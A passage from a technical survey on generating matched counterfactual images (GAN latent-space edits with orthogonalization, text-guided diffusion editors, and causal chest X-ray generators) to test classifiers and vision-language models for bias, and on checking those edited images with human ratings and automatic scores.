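To build a transect, Balakrishnan and colleagues project a random code onto the intersection of the boundaries for skin color, hair length and gender. The result is a nearby code for which all three linear scores are zero, which should give a face with medium skin tone, medium-length hair and ambiguous gender. Subtracting $s(z)\,n$ from a code moves it onto a single boundary, but moving it onto a second boundary usually shifts it slightly off the first. They therefore cycle through the boundaries repeatedly, and found that the code settled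 in fewer than 50 rounds. The three conditions restrict only three of the 512 dimensions, so different random codes still give different faces.

From this starting point $z_0$ they move to a grid of chosen scores. If $d_k$ is the displacement that raises score $k$ by 1 and leaves the other scores alone, then the image with target scores $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ is

$$G(z_0 + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3)$$

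In the main experiment, each attribute took two values, giving a 2×2×2 grid of eight faces. The target scores were −1.5 and 1.7 for skin color, −0.5 and 0 for hair length, and −1.75 and 1.75 for gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same values for every transect so that all grids covered roughly the same range. The grid does not include the ambiguous face at $z_0$.

A 2×2×2 grid contains twelve matched pairs, four for each attribute. For hair length, there is one pair for each combination of light or dark skin and male or female appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 grids with 8,000 faces in total, which gives 4,000 pairs for each attribute before any faces are discarded. Each added two-valued attribute doubles the number of faces that people have to rate, so five attributes would need 32 faces per grid.

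### Correcting directions that overlap

The algorithm needs displacements that change one score at a time, but moving along a fitted direction may change several. In Progressive GAN, Shen and colleagues compared directions by their dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. The correlations between the same attributes in the generated faces were similar, at 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. Older men were more likely to wear glasses in the celebrity photographs used to train the generator, and the generator reproduced this pattern.

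The side effects can be nearly as large as the intended change. When Shen and colleagues edited faces along the eyeglasses direction, the average score from an eyeglasses classifier rose by 0.24, and the score for age rose by 0.19.

Orthogonalization corrects this by removing from each direction the part that affects the other scores. An example with two-number codes shows how. Suppose the direction for hair length is $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and the direction for a feminine appearance is $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so a unit step along $n_1$ raises the hair-length score by 1 and the femininity score by 0.6. The corrected direction is

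$$v = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\,n_2 = (1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Moving by $v$ leaves the femininity score unchanged, because $0.64 \times 0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0$, but it raises the hair-length score by only 0.64. To raise it by the full 1, the tester divides $v$ by 0.64, which gives a displacement of (1, −0.75).

| Displacement | Length | Change in hair-length score | Change in femininity score |
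|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The displacement in the last row has a length of 1.25, so the corrected edit moves the code 25% further from its start than the uncorrected one. In general, the length grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, where $c$ is the dot product of the two directions. For gender and eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, $c = 0.52$ and the factor is 1.17. If $c$ were 0.95, the factor would be 3.2, and the code could easily move so far that the face changes in other respects. Correction therefore works best when the attributes overlap only moderately.

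Ramaswamy and colleagues use the same correction to turn any code directly into a matched pair. Their formula produces a second code with the opposite score on one attribute and the same score on another. In the example above, with no constant term $b$, a code whose hair-length score is $s$ would move by $-2s \times (1, -0.75)$ and end with a hair-length score of $-s$. They use their pairs as extra training data to make classifiers depend less on attributes such as gender, but the pairs would work equally well in a test.

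In StyleGAN2, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that shortening the hair without the correction also made faces look more masculine. The correction removed this unwanted change. It made little visible difference for skin color, which suggests that the skin color direction was already almost perpendicular to the others.

Anyone who implements the method from the pseudocode in Balakrishnan and colleagues should change two details. The printed step for a target score $c$ is

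$$\frac{c}{v \cdot n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$. This is correct only if $v$ already has length 1. With $v = (0.64, -0.48)$ and $c = 1$, it gives a displacement of about (1.25, −0.94), which raises the hair-length score by 1.25 instead of 1. Scaling $v$ to (0.8, −0.6) beforehand gives the right answer, (1, −0.75). The overshoot leaves the other score at zero change. It probably does little harm if the tester chooses the target scores by looking at the faces, but the actual scores will differ from the stated ones.

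The other problem is in the printed orthogonalization routine. It is supposed to make each direction perpendicular to the original directions of all the other attributes, but it corrects each one only against those earlier in the list, so the first direction doesn't change. If hair length came first in the example, lengthening the hair would still raise the femininity score by 0.6. In the published faces, the correction works for hair length, so either hair length came after gender in the list or the program differed from the pseudocode.

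A standard formula from linear algebra avoids both problems. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $N$, and none of them is a combination of the others, the required displacements are the columns of

$$N(N^{\mathsf{T}}N)^{-1}$$

For the example, the matrix gives (1, −0.75) for hair length and (0, 1.25) for femininity. Each changes its own score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The matrix also replaces the repeated projections at the start of the transect. Multiplying it by the list of the code's current scores and subtracting the result from the code moves the code onto all the boundaries in one step.

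### Why the picture can still change

Orthogonalization keeps the linear scores fixed, but these scores only estimate what the image will show, because the generator turns codes into pixels through many nonlinear layers. Moving a code exactly parallel to the fitted boundary for eyeglasses can still add glasses to the image if the true boundary is curved or the fitted one is slightly wrong.

This happened in StyleGAN's intermediate space, where Shen and colleagues found that the directions for age and eyeglasses were almost perpendicular. Making faces older still raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20, compared with 0.32 in the input space. They concluded that the generator had learned a style of old age that included glasses. Orthogonalization couldn't help because it subtracts the overlap between two directions, and these had almost none. It did work in the input space, where the directions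 overlapped, and the aged face in their example had no glasses. The intermediate space is usually the better choice, but a dot product near zero between two directions there is not evidence that an edit along one will leave the other attribute unchanged.

Orthogonalization also can't control attributes for which the tester has no direction. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed earrings on some of their faces, but they had not rated earrings as an attribute, so they could not have corrected for them. A tester can easily rate a new attribute and add its direction to the matrix, but each added constraint may lengthen the displacement. Even a rated attribute can change unintentionally, as facial hair did when the method gave long-haired men beards.

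Researchers have responded to these limits in different ways. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) attributes the failures of simple interpolation between codes to its assumptions about the shape of latent space. It trains StyleGAN2 on animal faces and plant leaves, and follows curved paths along which the image should appear to change smoothly. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) keeps the straight lines but applies them to a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of generator that also turns codes into faces. It edits movements of individual facial muscles, which often occur together. Where it has labels for the other muscles, it accounts for them when fitting each direction. Its training labels don't cover nuisances such as eyeglasses, so it makes the direction perpendicular to a separate eyeglasses direction, much as InterFaceGAN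 did in 2019.

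## Making matched images by editing real photographs and scans

StyleGAN2 generates portraits like those in its training data, so a tester can't easily use it to put a different face on a nurse standing in a hospital ward. Even with an ordinary portrait, the latent code that best reproduces the photograph is often hard to edit. A tester can instead use an image editor built on a diffusion model or a closely related flow model. The tester supplies the photograph and an instruction such as "give this person short hair", and the editor generates a new picture guided by both.

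### What written instructions gain and lose

The main advantage of text-guided editors over GANs is the range of attributes they can change. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on 169 attributes, including handlebar mustaches and slouchy beanies. With a GAN, each of these would need labeled examples and its own direction. Most of the editors handled hair, hats and glasses well but did poorly at turning the head. On CelebA photographs, Google's Nano Banana scored 88 out of 100 for hair edits and 63 for pose. GANs may still be the better tool for pose, which had the cleanest boundary of the five attributes that Shen and colleagues studied.

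Editors also make changes that nobody requested. Nair and colleagues used an AI model to record hair color, hairstyle, beard, glasses and four other features before and after each edit, and counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several editors turned the hair brown when told to cut it into a bob. On CelebA the rate ranged from 14 per 100 for Nano Banana to 64 for Flux-Dev, and all the editors made more of these changes to men, especially dark-skinned men. The counts are rough because the AI model agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time.

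Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, found that three other editors often lightened people's skin. They gave each editor 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin, but two AI judges found lighter skin in 62–71% of the results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the maximum, their scores averaged about 3.2 for images that the AI judges had scored at about 3.5 to 3.6. Narrower instructions, such as to lengthen the hair, may cause less lightening than an instruction to show someone as a doctor.

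Even a modest shift of this kind could mislead a tester who compares the edited photograph with the original. In a test of hair length, it is safer to have the editor produce both the short-haired and the long-haired version, because any lightening common to both cancels out. The tester can also describe in the instruction what should stay the same. When Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, features and hair, unwanted change of race in one editor fell by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people.

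Editors also lack the GAN's fixed scale. A GAN can move thousands of faces to the same hair-length score. *SliderEdit* (2025) describes ordinary instruction-based editors as all-or-nothing. *SliderEdit* and *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025) add a control for the strength of each instruction, and *FlowSlider* (2026) does this without additional training. These controls help, but half strength on two photographs may not produce hair of the same length. Edits can also be difficult to repeat exactly because an editor usually starts from random noise, whereas a stored latent code and network will reproduce the same face years later. Seo and colleagues fixed the random seed, but a tester may not be able to do this with a commercial editor, and the company may also replace the model.

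Direct comparisons of GANs and diffusion editors on the same edits are hard to find. Nair and colleagues write that GANs often produce unstable edits, but they tested no GAN. Other studies compare GANs with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and reconstruct it. In one test on celebrity faces, *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) found that a GAN made the most realistic images but didn't preserve the person's identity or the background. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) found that GANs were the worst at preserving the original scan. These results fit GANs' known difficulty reproducing a given picture, but they don't show that a diffusion editor would do better. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) compared GANs with diffusion models and found that GANs stayed closer to the balance of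 attributes in their training data, but it generated new faces instead of editing existing ones, and its diffusion models are now old.

### FOCUS and REFLECT

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* uses an instruction-based editor to test whether models that answer questions about pictures judge people by the race and gender their faces suggest. The test starts from 48 photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made ten versions of each photograph, a man and a woman for each of five apparent races: White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, contains these 480 edited images but not the originals, so every comparison is between two images made by the same editor.

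The researchers used the same instruction each time and changed only the target group. The editor had to preserve expression, surroundings, lighting and approximate age. Hairstyle and accessories could change if the new face would otherwise look incoherent. This exception makes the edits more natural but gives less control over what differs between the images.

To check the edits, the researchers had GPT-4o identify race and gender in a subset of FOCUS, and its answers matched the intended group for 97.9% of the images. People might classify some of the faces differently than this AI model did. Average pixel differences were about six times as large inside the face as outside it. Despite the instruction, the expression in 12.1% of the images differed from the most common one among versions of the same photograph.

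The researchers then built a benchmark called REFLECT and gave its three tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. In the paired task, the model compares two versions of a photograph and chooses the person who seems to earn more, seems better educated or would be more comfortable to approach for directions. Each photograph has ten versions, which form 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs give 2,160 pairs per question. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same face both times.

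The researchers discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer. The discard rate was 9% for education, 13% for income and 35% for approachability. For approachability, the share of comparisons kept also differed by about 11% between races, so those results may not represent how the models would judge the full set of faces.

The models favored men on income. White men often won, and Black women lost to almost every other group. Gemini's preferred group won 93% of the remaining comparisons, averaged over all pairs of groups. The models favored women on approachability. The results changed little when the prompt described the two pictures as the same person rather than as two different people. In a trial on income, changing this wording reversed at most 2.7% of the choices.

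These effects are very large, but the models in the paired task were prompted to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if the judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned a stereotype and follows this instruction will give the same answers as one that would apply the stereotype without being instructed to. The paired results show that the models associate faces with income, but not that they would use this association when screening job applicants.

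In the other two tasks in REFLECT, the models aren't asked for stereotypes, and the results are less consistent. In the multiple-choice task, the model sees one face and selects a salary bracket or level of education. DeepSeek gave almost everyone the same answer. On average, the other four models put men in higher salary brackets than women, and most non-White groups in lower brackets than White people. But when the researchers resampled the photographs to estimate uncertainty, the average gender gap was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question. On education, GPT-5 tended to choose the man in a pair as better educated, but rated women higher when it saw one face at a time.

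The salary task is closer to a real decision. The model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary after seeing a face and a short biography without names or gendered pronouns. The researchers paired each of 50 biographies per occupation with all 80 faces for that occupation, which made 24,000 cases. Llama's recommendations differed by race across all occupations combined. Neither race nor gender had a statistically significant overall effect for GPT-5 or Gemini, but both models showed significant effects in some occupations, such as a race effect for cooks with Gemini. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out when the occupations are combined.

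To test whether the choice of editor mattered, the researchers made 120 images from 12 of the photographs with OpenAI's gpt-5-image. They repeated only the multiple-choice task, with three models, and checked whether the gaps between groups had the same direction for both editors. Agreement ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the model, the question and whether the gap concerned race or gender. Chance would produce about 50%. The gaps are noisy with only two photographs per occupation, so the disagreements may not come from the change of editor. Still, the repeat gives little reason to trust the direction of a small gap measured with one editor, and it did not test the large paired effects.

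### Regenerating a scan from its causes

Written instructions are less suited to some changes to medical scans. In a chest X-ray, the beam usually enters from the back (PA) if the patient is standing, but often from the front (AP) if the patient can't stand. Changing the view alters the whole image, so the tester can't mark one region and tell an editor to leave the rest alone.

A structural causal model provides a different way to make the change. It represents each variable as the result of its direct causes, called parents, and of other influences particular to the case. For an X-ray $x$,

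$$x = f(u, p)$$

where $p$ contains the recorded parents, such as view and age, and $u$ stands for everything else that shapes the image, such as the patient's ribs and heart. Making a counterfactual image takes three steps. Abduction infers $u$ from the actual scan and its parents. Action changes one parent, for example from PA to AP. Prediction generates a new scan from the same $u$ and the changed parents.

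Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, implement these steps in a generator called RadCF. Its parents are view, sex, age and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. An encoder first compresses the scan into a smaller set of numbers, $z_0$. A flow model then connects $z_0$ to random noise $z_1$. In training, the network receives mixtures of the two,

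$$z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1. Given the mixture, $t$ and the parents, it learns to predict $z_1 - z_0$, the direction from the scan to the noise. This prediction is the velocity $v$.

For abduction, RadCF starts at the compressed scan and follows the velocity to the noise end, using the patient's actual parents $p$. For prediction, it starts from the resulting $u$ and runs backward with the changed parents $\tilde p$:

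$$u = z_0 + \int_0^1 v(z_t,t,p)\,dt, \qquad \tilde z_0 = u - \int_0^1 v(z_t,t,\tilde p)\,dt$$

The method approximates each integral with 200 small steps, and a decoder turns $\tilde z_0$ into the new X-ray. If the parents stay the same, the second calculation retraces the first and returns nearly the original scan. If only the view changes, the shared $u$ should preserve the patient's anatomy.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) argues that diffusion models are unsuited to abduction because adding and then removing noise destroys details specific to an image. RadCF partly avoids this because it maps images to noise deterministically and reversibly, although the encoder can still discard fine detail. The separation between $u$ and the parents is also imperfect. In one version of the generator, a simple classifier could predict the view from $u$ alone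 with an AUC of 0.967, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some information about the old view therefore carries over into the new image, even though a separate view classifier judged nearly all of RadCF's view changes successful.

A hospital may have too few scans to train such a generator from scratch. Xing and colleagues trained RadCF on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford, then adapted it to a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adapting to about 5,000 of the NIH X-rays, the generator changed the view successfully 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one trained only on those 5,000.

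Causal generators can use GANs as well as flow or diffusion models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used a GAN-style generator to make causal counterfactuals of celebrity faces. The method is causal because it explicitly lists the parents and makes assumptions about how they affect one another.

### Which other attributes may change

An edited X-ray can look realistic and still be the wrong image for the question a researcher wants to answer. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) distinguishes image counterfactuals, altered versions of an image, from causal counterfactuals, which also follow a model of causes and effects. The paper assumes that age affects both effusion and lung volume, and that effusion reduces lung volume. The table shows which other attributes may change under three ways of making the image.

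| Attribute the tester changes | Hold everything else fixed | Follow statistical associations | Follow the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | None | Effusion, lung volume | Effusion, lung volume |
| Effusion | None | Age, lung volume | Lung volume |
| Lung volume | None | Age, effusion | None |

Adding an effusion doesn't make a patient older, but a generator that follows associations may produce an older-looking patient because effusions are more common in old age. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed effusion, the age estimated from the image was off by an average of 9.7 years with the associative method, 3.8 with the causal one, and 3.5 when they held everything else fixed. Editing along a GAN's uncorrected attribute direction can cause the same error, as when adding glasses made faces look older.

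The opposite error is to leave out a change that should follow from the edit. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) argues that neither moving a latent code nor following a written instruction guarantees a causally correct result. For example, it argues that gray hair may never change when it should. A causal model specifies which changes should follow. Xing and colleagues tried one in which effusion affects the view, since sicker patients are less able to stand. When they changed effusion in 1,500 scans, the model also changed the view in 307.

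A tester checking for reliance on an incidental feature usually has to block such consequences. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an effusion classifier relies on age. If the generator makes patients older and gives some of them effusions as a result, a good classifier should change its answer for those patients. To test for reliance on age itself, the tester must keep effusion fixed. RadCF can also do this, by changing one parent and leaving the others at their actual values. Letting the consequences follow instead shows how the classifier's outputs would change if the patients really were older.

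A causal generator is still useful when everything else stays fixed, because it learns what each view looks like given the patient's age, sex and effusion status. This helps it avoid adding an effusion just because effusions are more common in one view. This works only for recorded parents, so if AP scans show tubes or other devices more often and the generator has no variable for them, changing the view to AP may add a tube. RadCF's method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the parents and the image, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that images and labels alone can't establish this.

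The arrows in the causal graph can also be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues reversed them in an experiment with colored digits, where they knew the true causes. The causal method then did as badly in each case as the worse of the two alternatives. Wrong arrows matter less to a tester who holds all the other parents fixed, because no change then passes along the arrows.

### Choosing a generator

A GAN is a good choice for portrait tests that need thousands of faces and vary a few attributes in measured steps. It makes sense if a suitable trained generator already exists and the tester can pay people to label several thousand images. It is a poor choice if the test has to use particular photographs or show people in varied surroundings.

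An instruction-based editor is usually better for those cases and for attributes that are easy to describe but rare in a GAN's training data. The tester should make both images of a pair with the same editor, state what must stay the same, and save the model version, the instruction and, if possible, the random seed. Skin tone needs particular attention when it isn't the attribute being tested.

A causal generator is worth the extra work when the attribute affects the whole image, as the view does in an X-ray, and often occurs with the condition the classifier should detect. It requires reliable records of the attribute, the condition, and any other attributes likely to interfere. Before making the images, the tester should decide which of these attributes to hold fixed.

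If the budget allows, the tester should make some of the pairs with a second generator, using enough source images to tell a real disagreement between the two generators' results from noise. Two photographs per occupation, as in the repeat of REFLECT, are probably too few.

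## Checking the images before using them

Before using a set of matched images, the tester has to check whether the chosen attribute changed, whether anything else changed, whether the images look real, and whether the correct answer is still the same.

For portraits, people without special training can do all four checks by eye. For medical scans, and for collections too large to rate by hand, researchers mostly use programs. Programs cost less than human raters, but they may have the same faults as the classifier being tested.

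### Asking people to rate the images

Balakrishnan and colleagues paid people to rate all 8,000 faces in their grids, as they had for the 5,000 random faces from which they learned their directions. In both rounds, they collected five ratings per image on each of eight scales: gender, facial hair, skin color, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked. The two rounds produced 520,000 ratings, took about ten hours and cost about $6,240 at 1.2 cents per rating.

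To check whether hair length changed, the tester compares the average hair-length ratings of the two images in a pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five ratings of an image typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of five ratings has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.045$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.06. A difference of 0.05 in one pair could easily be noise. Over 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.002. The tester can then detect a side effect too small to confirm in any single pair, such as longer hair making faces look slightly younger.

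Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for side effects by comparing groups of faces. In perfectly matched images, the male and female faces would have the same distribution of hair length, age and every other rated attribute. The grids came closer to this than three collections of photographs did, especially in hair length. Beards and makeup, which the grids did not control, still differed sharply between the male and female faces.

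The observers' ratings also serve as the correct answers, so a failed edit doesn't count as a classifier error. But if observers see a woman in one image of a hair-length pair and a man in the other, the pair no longer isolates hair length. Smaller shifts matter too when the test measures the classifier's scores instead of its answers. If observers rate a face "probably female" with short hair and "clearly female" with longer hair, a small rise in the classifier's gender score may only reflect that change in perception.

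### What pruning does to the sample

After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues removed every image with an average rating of "likely fake" (0.75) or higher. They also removed faces with ambiguous attributes, meaning an average rating between 0.4 and 0.6 for gender or skin color, or between 0.3 and 0.5 for hair length. This left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. They then removed children and teenagers for the comparison with a benchmark of adult parliamentarians, which left 5,335.

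Removing 29% of the images breaks up many more than 29% of the pairs. If each image had the same independent chance of removal, both images would survive in 51% of pairs, and all eight faces would survive in only 7% of grids. The true shares are probably higher, because faces in the same grid start from the same code and tend to share its flaws. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared groups of images, so they could keep a face whose partner had been removed. But the groups then no longer contain exactly the same starting faces, as matching was meant to ensure they would. A tester who compares images pair by pair has to discard the partner of each removed image too.

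Pruning can also hide the effect that the test is looking for. Suppose a tester generates 100 women, each with long hair and with short hair. The classifier misclassifies 10% of the faces whose gender is clear to observers and 30% of the ambiguous ones. Short hair makes more of the women ambiguous:

| | Clear faces | Ambiguous faces | Error rate before pruning | Error rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
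| Long hair | 90 | 10 | 12% | 10% |
| Short hair | 60 | 40 | 18% | 10% |

Short hair raises the error rate by six points before pruning and appears to have no effect afterwards. Reporting the pruned figure is reasonable, since it is hard to blame a classifier for errors on faces that people disagree about. But some real women with short hair look ambiguous to strangers, and those errors would affect them. I expect most readers of a bias test to want both figures and the number of images removed from each group.

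Those numbers also matter for the realism filter. A generator may render a rare combination of attributes badly because it has seen few examples. Removing the unrealistic images then leaves fewer images of the combination for which real photographs were already scarce, and those that remain may be its most conventional-looking examples.

### Beards and earrings

Balakrishnan and colleagues found two side effects in their images: beards on long-haired men and earrings on dark-skinned women. These affected the analysis very differently.

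The beards may have come from the training photographs, in which long-haired men tend to have facial hair, or from the editing method. In either case, facial hair was on the rating form, so the tester can count how often a beard appeared and adjust for it statistically when estimating the effect of hair length. Without this adjustment, the beards can hide an effect of the longer hair.

Nobody had rated which faces wore earrings, so Balakrishnan and colleagues couldn't adjust for them. This matters for their main finding, that skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, because earrings could have helped the classifier recognize dark-skinned women and hidden part of a real effect.

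Raters who see one image and one question at a time are unlikely to report a feature, such as an earring, that differs between the two images of a pair. Showing some raters both images side by side and asking what differs would help. Once someone has noticed such a feature, it is easy to rate and correct for.

Other ways of steering a GAN have similar side effects. In *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023) edited StyleGAN2 faces with several methods, including InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace, and used classifiers to track the results over 10,000 images per setting. Changing one attribute often shifted others. With both InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace, moving faces in one direction along the gender axis made fewer of them look happy. In a test of whether a smile classifier depends on gender, this would change the correct answer in some pairs.

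### Automatic scores

Untrained observers can't tell whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and radiologists' time is expensive, so researchers who edit medical images usually rely on automatic scores. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2023) derives three such scores from properties that any correct counterfactual must have. Below, $C_{p \to q}(x)$ is the image that a generator makes from $x$ when the attributes change from $p$ to $q$, and $d$ measures how different two images are.

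Composition tests what happens when the tester requests no change. The result should be the original image, so the error is

$$d\big(x,\; C_{p \to p}(x)\big)$$

Reversibility tests whether the generator can undo its own edit. The tester changes an attribute, changes it back, and compares the result with the original:

$$d\big(x,\; C_{q \to p}(C_{p \to q}(x))\big)$$

Effectiveness is how fully the edited image has the attributes it should have. A separate classifier, which Monteiro and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle, predicts each attribute from the image. Its prediction should match the new value for the attribute the tester changed and the original value for every other attribute.

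Melistas and colleagues added realism as a criterion in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*. They measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from real and generated images. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. They also proposed a score for minimality, which requires the edited image to stay as close to the original as the requested change allows.

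No single score is enough to check the images. As *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* points out, a program that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility. Its output would also look perfectly realistic, and only the effectiveness score would reveal the failure. Composition is measured without editing the image, so a good score shows that the generator can reproduce an image but not how well it edits one.

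*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, comparing the result of changing several attributes one after another with the result of changing them all at once. GAN grids pass automatically when they add fixed displacements to a latent code, because the sum is the same either way. An instruction-based editor may well produce a different face if it lengthens the hair and then darkens the skin than if it does both at once.

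### Reading the scores for an X-ray generator

Xing and colleagues used these scores to compare RadCF, their causal generator of chest X-rays, with three others. The table shows the results of changing the view from front to back or back to front. The first four numeric columns report effectiveness. For composition, reversibility and realism, lower scores are better. The realism score is the Kernel Inception Distance, a metric related to FID, multiplied by 100.

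| Generator | View changed | Effusion kept | Sex kept | Age error | Composition | Reversibility | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 97.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% | 8.5 years | 0.045 | 0.091 | 7.01 |
| Diffusion | 95.7% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 7.3 years | 0.032 | 0.067 | 3.02 |
| Image-space flow | 98.4% | 76.2% | 93.1% | 7.6 years | 0.011 | 0.048 | 1.98 |
| RadCF | 99.6% | 72.6% | 94.8% | 6.0 years | 0.017 | 0.116 | 0.53 |

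RadCF changed the view most reliably and made the most realistic scans, but it was the worst at restoring the original. The image-space flow was best at restoring the original and at reproducing an unedited scan.

The "effusion kept" column is the relevant one for testing whether an effusion classifier relies on the view, because it concerns the correct answer. The effusion checkers behind it make many mistakes. On real scans they reached an AUC of 0.863 for one view and 0.812 for the other, so they would also misread many unedited scans. If they were always right, RadCF's 72.6% would mean that the correct answer changed in more than a quarter of the pairs, which would ruin the test. When Xing and colleagues used RadCF to change only the patient's age, the figure was still at most 82.7%. The view edits seem to disturb effusion more than the age edits do, though some of that gap may arise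 because a different checker judges the scan once its view has changed.

The age column is easier to interpret because it has a baseline. The checker's average error on real scans was 5.1 years, so most of RadCF's 6.0-year error probably comes from the checker. A tester should first run every checker on the unedited images and report the result next to the score for the edited ones.

The result also depends on which checker the tester chooses. Xing and colleagues used six publicly available models to check the scans in which they had tried to add or remove an effusion. RadCF's measured success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across these models, compared with 65.9% when measured with their own checkers. The six models ranked the generators in nearly the same order. Such scores are therefore reasonable for choosing between generators, but they don't reliably show what share of the edits worked.

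### Checkers with the same faults as the classifier

Suppose a gender classifier relies on hair length. The tester lengthens the hair in many portraits and uses a second classifier, trained on the same photographs, to check that gender stayed the same. The second classifier probably relies on hair too, so its prediction will also change in many of the pairs where the first classifier's does. The tester will discard those pairs as failed edits, and the remaining pairs will make the first classifier look much less dependent on hair than it is.

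A shared fault can also make a failed edit look successful. Small patterns that people don't notice can change a classifier's output. An image with such a pattern is called an adversarial example. If a generator happens to add a pattern that classifiers associate with eyeglasses, the checker may label the face as wearing glasses when it isn't.

Researchers ran into this problem while trying to explain classifiers by generating images with changes that flip the classifier's answer. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that tiny adversarial-like changes often scored well. It proposed counting an edit as successful only if a second classifier also assigns the image to the new class, on the assumption that such changes usually fool only one model. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) used a committee of other classifiers in place of human experts,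 but trained them on the same data as the classifier being explained. Adding classifiers helps only if they have different faults. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that its checks would miss a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data.

The hierarchical autoencoder in Xing and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of what happens when a generator trains against classifiers, because its final training stage used the outputs of five fixed classifiers as a guide. When it edited effusion, its success rate with the checkers was 99.1%, far higher than RadCF's. But its realism score was much worse (12.82, against RadCF's 0.83), the apparent sex changed in 23% of the scans, and the age error was 14.7 years. With the six outside models, its success rate was 63–77%, still the highest of any generator. The training therefore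 produced changes that other models classify as effusion, but it badly degraded the rest of the scan.

A tester can reduce the circularity by training the checker on images in which the suspected feature doesn't help to predict the label. Xing and colleagues trained a separate effusion checker for each of the two views, so recognizing the view couldn't help either checker predict effusion. In the hair-length example, the equivalent would be to train the gender checker on photographs in which men and women have the same range of hair lengths. Human observers are a better check for faces because they are unlikely to react to an invisible pattern, although they too may judge gender partly by hair.

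A classifier trained on edited scans might also pass a test by learning how the generator edits them. Xing and colleagues added edited scans to a classifier's training data to make it less dependent on the view. To guard against this problem, they tested the classifier with scans from a separately trained version of the generator.

### Checking where an edit changed the picture

With an edited photograph, the tester can compare it with the original to see which pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) builds an automatic check on this idea. The paper tests whether vision-language models' explanations hold up when an editor changes the feature the model cited, such as the strings of a tennis racket.

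Their program first finds the object that the edit should affect and outlines it, leaving a small margin. If the edit adds an object, the program outlines it in the edited image, since the original doesn't contain it. Next it aligns the two images, because editors often shift or stretch the whole picture slightly and every edge would otherwise count as a change. It then marks each pixel whose color, edges or local structure changed by more than a set amount. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The editor retries each failed edit once, which succeeds about 20% of the time, and Ding and colleagues leave out the rest.

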